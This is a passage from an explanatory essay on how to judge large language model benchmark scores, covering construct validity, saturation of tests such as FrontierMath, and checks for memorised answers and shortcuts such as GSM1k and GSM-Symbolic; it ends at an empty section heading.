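If a developer's models improved from 50 to 80 percent accuracy per digit, their score for whole answers would rise by only 11 points. An improvement from 90 to 99 percent would raise it by 55 points. Someone who saw only the scores for whole answers might think the model had suddenly learned arithmetic.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) recounts a dispute among researchers in 2022 and 2023 about such jumps. Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were "emergent", meaning absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, accuracy began to rise suddenly once training used more than about 10²² operations. Ganguli and colleagues warned that unpredictable abilities would be hard to regulate, especially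 if they included deception.

In "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023), Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of scoring rule can determine whether an ability seems to emerge. The ten-digit example shows how this can happen, but it doesn't prove that every reported jump happened this way. In 2024, Ruan and colleagues used the scores of weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on some of the tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, so at least some of the surprising results were predictable.

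A strict score can still be the right one. An account number with one wrong digit is useless, so a customer would notice the jump from 35 to 90 percent and wouldn't care that accuracy per digit had risen smoothly. A researcher forecasting the next model would learn more from accuracy per digit.

What a score means also depends on how well random guessing would do. The tasks that Kearns analysed have between 2 and 19 answer options. With two options, guessing gives 50 percent, so a score of 60 percent is 20 percent of the way from guessing to a perfect score: (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. With 19 options, guessing gives about 5 percent, and the same score is 58 percent of the way.

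### What the questions measure

A test with a precise score and a correct answer key can still have poor construct validity, because its questions may measure something other than what its name suggests. Chandra and colleagues, whose benchmark tests well-defined calculations, point out that physicists also build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn those questions into calculations. A score of 98 percent on the benchmark is therefore strong evidence that a model can do well-defined calculations, but weak evidence that it can do the rest of physics research.

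Many benchmark papers are less careful. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed benchmark papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

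| What the reviewers found | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures the ability | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, which is common for words like "harmlessness". The reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other. Two people reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, so the percentages may not apply to the tests in a product announcement.

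Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability.
2. Keep other skills from affecting the score.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole task.
4. Explain the limits of any reused questions.
5. Prepare for contamination, the presence of test questions in training data.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the errors.
8. Argue for the test's validity.

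The AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems. Its creators wrote new problems, had people check them and reported results over several runs. But they didn't analyse whether models failed because they misread the text, reasoned badly or made arithmetic errors. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

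*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts from psychology of what it would take to show that a benchmark measures reasoning. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that reasoning be a real attribute of the model and that differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too demanding for now. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow operations such as addition, but not for anything as broad as reasoning.

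Samuel Messick and Michael Kane applied validity to the conclusions people draw from a test rather than to the test itself. On their inferential account, someone who uses a reasoning score to choose a model for filling in tax forms needs evidence that the score supports that use, but doesn't have to decide whether reasoning is a real attribute. Freiesleben objects that this account offers little help with deciding what "reasoning" means.

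Freiesleben prefers the account that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. They defined an ability by its place in a nomological network, a set of expected relationships with tasks and with other abilities. To build a reasoning benchmark in this way, researchers would go through four steps:

1. Write down the network. It might include tasks such as continuing number sequences and solving syllogisms, a positive relationship with working memory and no relationship with emotional intelligence.
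2. Build a test for each task, and check that it agrees with other tests of the same task.
3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score, and compare many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores (convergent validity) and be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores (discriminant validity).
4. If the results don't match the network, revise the tests or the network.

The last step requires judgment. Suppose models do very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, as some studies suggest. The tests may be poor, or the two abilities may not go together in language models as they do in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. He starts from a theory of human abilities because people will understand the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, but he accepts that abilities may turn out to be related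 differently in language models.

Borsboom replies that correlations are never enough, however strong. Freiesleben answers that if real causes exist, they should produce these correlations, so checking for the correlations is at least necessary. For someone who has to make a decision, the accounts differ less than they seem to, because both Messick's approach and Cronbach and Meehl's would require evidence that models with higher reasoning scores fill in tax forms better.

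### Separating capability from size

Correlations between benchmarks are hard to interpret because larger models tend to do better on almost everything. If ten small models score around 30 percent on tests of arithmetic and sarcasm, and ten large models score around 80 percent on both, the two scores will be strongly correlated across all 20 models. But among models of the same size, those that are better at arithmetic may be no better at sarcasm.

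Real results look like this. Kearns describes a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which the average correlation between tests was 0.73. One general factor accounted for about two thirds of the variation in scores, and the researchers compared it to general intelligence in people. Kearns suspected that such factors mostly stand in for size, and built what he calls a structured capabilities model to separate the two. In simplified form, it has two parts:

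capability = effect of size × log(number of weights) + a remainder specific to the model

test score = effect of capability × capability + error specific to the test

Ilić and Gignac used ordinary factor analysis, which leaves model size out of the first equation. Ruan and colleagues used a scaling-law method that has no error term in the second equation, so a quirk of one test, such as confusing instructions, affects the estimate of the capability.

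Kearns fitted all three statistical models to the scores of 4,395 publicly available language models on 19 tasks. His model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it had no dominant factor. His model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting better than the scaling-law method did.

This supports measuring capabilities separately from both size and individual test scores, but it doesn't show what causes a model to succeed, as Kearns acknowledges. Many of the 4,395 models may also be closely related. Ilić and Gignac removed most of the 3,862 models they took from an earlier version of the same leaderboard, partly because they were redundant. Companies often keep the size of their best models secret, so outsiders can't apply the method to those models directly. A reader can still use the main idea that two mathematics benchmarks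 are better evidence of mathematical ability if they agree more with each other than with a test of sarcasm.

### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems. For each one, they spent weeks on a research project and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

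In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. "All solved" means that each problem had been solved by at least one model at some point, but no single run had solved them all.

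The two percentages come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, leaving 43. Two of these are public, and Epoch AI normally scores models on the other 41, so 97.6 percent fits 40 correct answers. The changes to the test can't explain a rise from 5 percent to nearly 100, so most of the rise reflects better models. But they could matter when the difference between scores from before and after June is small.

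Once models score near the top, the test can no longer rank them. The 95 percent interval for 40 out of 41 runs from about 87 to 99.6 percent, which includes the 90.2 percent that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored. But the result still disproves the claim that no language model can solve such problems. The test can also still measure progress in cheaper or smaller models, which may have plenty of room to improve, as DeepSeek and GLM do on TheoPhysEval. When two models have similar scores, comparing their costs can be informative. For example, the TheoPhysEval run with web access cost $116 for Astra and $240 for Opus.

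Models can reach an answer in different ways and get the same score. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, said in a comment quoted by 量子位 that earlier AI attempts had looked for numerical shortcuts. Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Epoch AI gives one point for a correct final answer and none for the reasoning, so a solution that reached the correct answer by a shortcut would have received the same score.

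The same model can look very weak on the next test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent, and four other AIs solved none. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. Astra scored 97.6 percent on one test of research mathematics and 3 percent on the other because the first uses problems whose authors already knew the answer, while the second began with problems nobody had solved.

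### A checklist, applied to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, reports a score of 62.7 percent in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The 99.9 percent score required a custom adapter, according to Buntz (2026) in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. Both ARC-AGI-3 scores can be correct, because the model was tested as part of a different system each time.

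Combined indexes give a broader view. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index, at about 40 percent of the cost per task. On Epoch AI's index, Astra led overall by 166 to 164. But its lead depends on the field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

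The table applies the checklist to the FrontierMath score.

| Question to ask | GPT-6 Astra's 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|
| Which system took the test? | Astra with tools. The harness matters, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores show |
| How many questions were there? | Probably 41, which gives an interval of about 87 to 99.6 percent |
| Has anyone checked the answer key? | Yes. Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in June 2026 |
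| What earns a point? | A correct final answer, with no credit for a proof |
| Who ran the test, and who paid for it? | OpenAI published the score. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems |
| What do the questions cover? | Research-level problems with known answers that a program can check |
| Do other tests of the same ability agree? | Epoch AI's mathematics index does. The Erdős test, on open problems, gives 3 percent |
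| Is there room left at the top? | Almost none, so it can't show whether the next model is better |

OpenAI has access to some of the problems, which is a reason to compare its models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* did this for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 percent of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the 20 that it couldn't. An unfair advantage would produce the opposite result. With so few problems, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time.

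The completed table narrows the headline to the claim that, given suitable tools, GPT-6 Astra gets the right final answer to most research-level mathematics problems of the kind that specialists can set and a program can check. The evidence for that claim is strong. "Astra does mathematics at 98 percent" would also cover proofs, open problems and choosing what to work on, which Tier 4 does not test.

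## Rule out memorised answers and shortcuts

In the early 1900s the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was getting his answers from the movements of the people questioning him. When they asked questions they didn't know the answers to, Hans stopped getting them right.

Language models can use shortcuts too. In a task called natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019 that models for this task relied heavily on how many words the two sentences shared, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) recount in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*. Given "The lawyer was thanked by the judge", such a model would wrongly decide that "The lawyer thanked the judge" follows, because all its words appear in the first sentence.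 Relying on shared words can still earn a good score, because sentences that follow from each other often do share words.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a model correctly answers a published question about how many pencils are in 12 boxes of 8. It may have memorised this question and its answer, or memorised the solution to a near copy and put in the new numbers. It may be reacting to a surface cue, for example by multiplying whenever a question contains "boxes of". Or it may have a general method for problems like this. The answer is 96 in every case, but the explanations predict different results when somebody changes the question.

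| Change to the question | Memorised question | Memorised near copy | Surface cue | General method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers, same steps | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| A new problem with the same cue | Wrong | Wrong, unless it resembles another known problem | Right | Right |
| A new problem where the cue is misleading | Wrong | Wrong, unless it resembles another known problem | Wrong | Right |
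| The same problem under an unfamiliar rule | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right, if the method can use the new rule |

A model can recall some answers and work out others. Lin counts "LLMs just memorize the training data" as a misconception but accepts that models sometimes reproduce training text word for word. A model with a sound method can also make mistakes when the new numbers are larger, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that it had memorised anything.

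### Searching the training data

The easiest check is to look for the test questions in the training data. Most companies keep this data secret, so testers often search the web instead. *BenchMarker* (2026) automates this search. A program looks for a question together with its answer, and a language model judges whether any page contains both almost word for word. A page that only states the fact behind the answer doesn't count.

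When a developer publishes a model's training data, researchers can search it for test questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the data used to train OLMo, a family of open models, looking for runs of 13 tokens that matched two inference benchmarks, MNLI and the deliberately harder ANLI. They found matches for the first sentence or passage in 72 percent of the questions in ANLI's first round, but in only 21 percent of MNLI's. ANLI's passages come from Wikipedia, and the training data contained much of this source material but few of the questions. Long second sentences, which people had written for the tests, turned up in only 1 to 4 percent of questions on either benchmark.

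A word-for-word search misses paraphrases and translations, and a web search misses anything that is no longer online. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compared a web search with a test of what six models could recall of MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions. For science and technology, the recall test found signs of memorisation in 55.9 percent of cases, about 38 percentage points more than the web search suggested.

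Recall tests can also suggest memorisation where there is none. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid one word in each question and asked the model Qwen3.8-27B to fill it in. On tasks with pairs of sentences, it got 43–70 percent of the words exactly right. This fell to 23–35 percent when they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the question. The model had copied many of the earlier answers from the other sentence.

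A recall test can miss memorisation if the model won't recite. For *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, researchers gave three leading models the first 35 percent of each long question and asked for the rest. They found no strong evidence of memorisation, but the models usually didn't attempt a faithful continuation. By Harding and Sharadin's reasoning, the result therefore doesn't show that the models were unable to produce one.

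Even a confirmed match between a test passage and the training data doesn't show that the model benefited from it. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed or shuffled words in the questions and checked whether models handled the changes better when the original passage was in OLMo's training data. The average difference over 80 comparisons was −0.8 points. Only seven showed a clear difference, and these went in both directions.

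### New questions of the same kind

A more direct test is to write new questions that match the old ones and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, and called the new set GSM1k.

Writers saw three GSM8K problems that took a given number of steps to solve and wrote a new one with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further audit. The answers still tended to be slightly larger than in GSM8K, so Zhang and colleagues dropped some problems to make the sizes match, which left 1,205.

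They checked the match in three ways:

- People tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five. They succeeded 21.8 percent of the time in 1,205 attempts, and guessing would give 20 percent. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in nine.
- Fourteen people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could from each set. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new problems were no harder for them.
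- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Nearly all versions of Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models did worse on them. The leading models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. Memorisation can't fully explain the results even for the models with large drops. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

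Zhang and colleagues also tested whether contamination caused the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, as we would expect if they had partly memorised it. But the Llemma models showed almost no drop, even though their developers found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Another model, Math-Shepherd, had one of the largest drops despite giving GSM8K's text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about the solutions got into its training in some other way. Developers can also inflate a score by collecting training problems similar to the benchmark, or by releasing whichever version of a model does best on it.

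Leading models may have shown no drop because their developers filtered the data better, or because the models had become good enough that having seen the questions no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and they doubt that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

### How large a gap has to be

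Suppose a model finds the error in 180 of 200 published contracts, or 90 percent, and in 164 of 200 new ones, or 82 percent. The gap is 8 points, and its 95 percent interval is

0.08 ± 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/200 + 0.82 × 0.18/200) = 0.08 ± 0.068

The gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points. With 1,000 contracts in each set and the same scores, the range would be 5 to 11 points.

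This calculation makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the new contracts may be harder. To check, the tester can ask lawyers who have seen neither set to review both. Suppose they find 85 percent of the errors in the old contracts and 80 percent in the new ones, with 400 reviews of each set. Their 5-point gap suggests that difficulty explains most of the model's gap. The remaining 3 points have an interval of about −6 to 12, so there is no longer good evidence of memorisation.

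If the lawyers reviewed only the new contracts, the tester could compare their scores with the model's but could not tell whether the two sets were equally hard. The lawyers also need to do enough reviews. If they scored 85 percent on both sets, the model's extra gap would be the full 8 points, but its interval would still just include zero because the lawyers' scores are uncertain too.

People and models don't always find the same things hard, so equal human scores aren't enough to show that the two sets are equally hard for models. The tester should also match features known to trouble models, such as length and the size of the numbers, and mix the sets together so that graders don't know which set a question came from. An older model that can't have seen either set provides another comparison, as GPT-2 did for GSM1k.

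### New questions without the old cues

New questions can rule out memorised answers and still contain the same shortcuts as the old ones. MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, has such shortcuts. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a simple program that looked only at the second sentence of each pair, which isn't enough to tell whether it follows from the first. The program still chose the right label 54.3 percent of the time, while guessing among the three labels would give about 33 percent. The people who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words like "not" and "never", which the program could use as clues.

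To separate this shortcut from memorisation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models on 368 new questions built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other models wrote most of the second sentences. For 168 questions, these two models followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and for another 148 they had to avoid the best-known cues. The other 52 questions paired sentences from different versions of the same article. Volunteers labelled every question without seeing the intended label, and the researchers kept only the questions where the labels agreed.

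They then removed words and measured how much of each model's performance above chance remained:

share kept = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)

A model whose accuracy falls from 90 to 67 percent on a task with three possible labels keeps about 59 percent of its advantage over random guessing. Removing the nouns turns "The council never approved the budget" into "The never approved the". A reader can't tell what the sentence is about, but "never" is still a clue that the label is contradiction. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes that clue.

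| Version of the new questions | MNLI's style | Without the best-known cues |
|---|---|---|
| All words present: correct answers | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| No nouns: share kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs: share kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The ranges cover all eight models, except in the last row, which leaves out Grok 4.7. None of the models could have memorised these questions, yet they all kept more of their performance when the cues remained. When the cue words were removed, the advantage reversed. The models therefore used the shortcut when they had little else to go on. But they didn't depend on the shortcut, since they also got at least 93 percent right on complete questions without the best-known cues. A high score on MNLI can't show how a model reached its answers.

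The comparison has some weaknesses. Most questions had a label from only one volunteer, no volunteer was a native English speaker, and the sentences without cues were longer. But length alone can't easily explain the large reversal in every model tested.

A model can also do well without the relevant text because it already knows the answer. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, and six models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance performance, probably because they already knew the biology. Using that knowledge is a shortcut if the test is meant to measure how well a model reads a passage, rather than what it knows about biomedicine.

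### New names, numbers and irrelevant details

Writing and checking a thousand new problems takes many people. A cheaper method is to turn old problems into templates. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K problems with blanks and filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 problems. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and five of them show the range of results:

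| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

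Any score on 100 questions varies by chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, checks whether this could explain the variation in a model's score across the 50 versions of the test, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had found striking. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1 percent. If the questions were independent, chance alone would give its scores a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or about 4.1 points, which is more than the actual 3.0.

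The drop from old to new problems was also less certain than it looked. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each score on the 100 original problems as exact. Gemma2-9b-it scored 87 percent on them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 79 to 92, which just includes its average on the new problems. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new problems, and one did significantly better. The 25 models together gave weak evidence of a drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues now concede in an appendix that their results aren't significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they don't adopt those assumptions.

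The new problems also had larger numbers. One original problem had 62 toys, but its template allowed only totals between 100 and 500. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often Phi-3.5-mini made addition mistakes and estimated that this change alone would lower its score on that problem by 4.5 points. Its score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points. If other templates have the same flaw, much of the drop could come from harder sums rather than reliance on memorised steps.

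Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested this with 20 of the original models. Their analysis compares each new problem with the original from the same template. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the template + effect of being a new version + effect of large numbers

To measure the last part, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in a problem. A problem with the numbers 12 and 500 gets 1.08 + 2.70 = 3.78. Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions when the analysis left out this sum. Including it made the drop no longer significant for four of those eight. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, they could find no explanation except reliance on learned patterns.

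A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 templates are too few to detect a small one. The models were old and had fewer than 30 billion weights each, so these results don't describe current leading models.

The criticism of the numbers doesn't explain the much larger drops caused by irrelevant details. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on those problems. The added details may not all have been irrelevant, since somebody who mentions that five kiwis were small might be hinting that they don't count. But in another problem, o1-preview was clearly wrong to take 10 percent off the current prices because they had been lower the year before. It answered $261.90 instead of $291. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no human scores for these problems, so we can't tell how often people would make the same mistakes.

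*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated this part of the study with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where the original researchers worked, hadn't released the problems with irrelevant details, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 problems. The models' scores fell about as much as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then judged which of the new details could not reasonably affect the answer, and only 117 problems passed. On those problems, the three models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which chance could explain.

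GPT-4o is especially informative because the same version was available in 2024. It lost more than 30 points in the original test and almost nothing on the 117 filtered problems, which suggests ambiguous details caused much of its original drop. But the filter may also have removed details that were irrelevant but tempting, and the sample is too small to rule out a loss of a few points. When Claude Opus 4.6 filtered the problems instead, it kept 36 percent of them rather than 12 percent, and the drop was still not significant.

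A separate study from August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, started from the same 100 problems. Adding distracting context made performance collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Stronger models' performance also mostly held up when the wording and format changed.

### Changed rules

Another method is to change a rule so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 35 + 46 equals 82. A model that has only learned ordinary addition will answer 81. In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested language models on base-9 addition and other familiar tasks with altered rules. The models could often do some of the altered tasks, but did considerably worse than under the usual rules. The researchers also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood each new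 rule, since a model that misreads the instructions may fail for that reason alone.

These experiments are evidence that the models of 2023 relied partly on familiar patterns, but not that they had no general method, because people also do better with practice. Most adults can learn to add in base 9, but they would be slower and make more mistakes than in base 10. To interpret a drop in a model's score, a tester would need to know how much people's scores fall when they get the same instructions and enough time.

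Researchers have more control if they train the model themselves. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses iGSM, a program by Ye and colleagues that generates word problems in the style of GSM8K. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16. The program can generate more than 90 trillion solution patterns, not counting changes in names, numbers or wording, which is far too many for a model to memorise.

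When researchers train a model on problems from a generator, they know exactly which problems it has seen, and they can train it on short problems and test it on longer ones. The generator also records the full calculation, so they can check each step as well as the final answer. However, the results apply only to models trained in this way, so we can't use them to work out what a commercial assistant has memorised from the web.

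### Private questions

Testers can keep new questions secret so that later models can't train on them. Zhang and colleagues initially withheld GSM1k for this reason. They promised to release it in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models scored 95 percent on it. But to test commercial models, they had to send the problems to the companies' servers. They thought the companies were unlikely to train on these problems, but held back some extra ones in case that happened.

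Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find, because outsiders can't check the answer key or notice that a supposedly irrelevant detail matters. Later researchers had to guess whether their own versions were similar to the unreleased problems from GSM-Symbolic. Setting a release date, as Zhang and colleagues did, at least lets others check the questions eventually. Until then, an outside auditor could review them under a confidentiality agreement.

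A model may have memorised a near copy of a private question if the question's writers adapted it from a textbook. Keeping a question private also doesn't remove cues in its wording that could give away the answer.

### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future. Unsolved problems in mathematics have a similar advantage, but forecasting questions usually get an answer within months, whether or not anyone predicts it correctly. The forecasting website Metaculus uses forecasting questions to compare AI systems with people. Its *FutureEval* (2026) describes a leaderboard on which every model gets the same prompt, and tournaments in which developers enter their own forecasting bots.

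In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus had 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them, for comparison with the ten best bots. Metaculus ran a similar comparison in the second quarter of 2025, when ten professionals answered 96 of 348 questions.

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one bot placed 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and another placed 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those ranks are less impressive if we count only forecasters who answered more than three quarters of the questions. Among them, the two bots placed 37th of 51 and 33rd of 54.

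The bots can include news searches and several models, so these results don't show what one model could do alone. The results also cover only forecasting. A bot's score on any single question is partly luck, because an event with a 70 percent probability should fail to happen three times in ten, so reliable comparisons need many questions and months of waiting.

A forecasting score also means little without other forecasters to compare it with. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record is unimpressive if every question is as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Metaculus deals with this by giving bots and professional forecasters the same questions.

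Questions about the future still allow shortcuts. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, also compares AI systems with people. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. But some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and the forecasters receive the current market price. If a bet that pays a dollar is priced at 63 cents, traders think the event has roughly a 63 percent chance, and a forecaster could submit that estimate as its own.

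Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, asked how well a forecaster would do on ForecastBench's market questions by copying the market price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough finished market questions, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had reliably done better. The superforecasters' median forecast and an AI system called Cassi came close.

An AI system and a group of experts could therefore tie on the market questions because both stayed close to the price they were given. To find out what either adds, testers can compare both with a program that only copies the price. They can also ask the same questions again without giving the price.

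## Decide what a failure shows

A forecaster can look better than it is by copying the market price, but a model can also look worse when a test requires something besides the ability its makers wanted to measure.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, compare this to a student who knows the subject but fails the exam because of nerves. Researchers often point out that a model may pass a test without having the ability, but they rarely consider that it may fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf see this as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without a good reason. They describe two forms:

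- Auxiliary oversight is the assumption that a failure always shows that the ability is missing.
- Mechanistic chauvinism is the assumption that a model lacks real ability if it succeeds in a different way from people. If a model adds numbers by a general method that no person uses, Millière and Rathkopf would still say that it can add. They wouldn't say so of a giant table of memorised sums, which is no help with new ones.

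### Failing despite having the ability

An auxiliary factor is something outside the ability under test that lowers performance. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish extra task demands, too little computation, and interference inside the model.

Their example of an extra demand comes from a 2024 study of grammar by Hu and Frank. A tester can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or can compare the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences. The models often did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities. Answering the question requires a model to judge sentences explicitly, which is a separate skill from being sensitive to grammar. But a proofreader needs that skill too, so the question is the better test for someone who wants a model to proofread.

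A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. A chain of thought helps with this, as earlier sections described. Millière and Rathkopf also discuss Huginn, an experimental model that can repeat an internal calculation before it produces a word. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because the "____ were too big". With the same weights, Huginn favored "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

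When a model has learned two ways to do a task, one can interfere with the other. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around. It developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering until further training removed them.

People could use auxiliary factors to excuse any failure, so each excuse needs its own test. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on letter analogies, such as "if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO becomes MNQ." Lewis and Mitchell put the alphabet in a new order, and the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new order forces a model to count positions, which models do badly without tools. If they are right, a model that can run code to count should do about as well as it did with the normal alphabet. Whether a factor is auxiliary also depends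 on the claim, since counting is auxiliary in a test of analogies but not in a test of counting.

### Apple's puzzles

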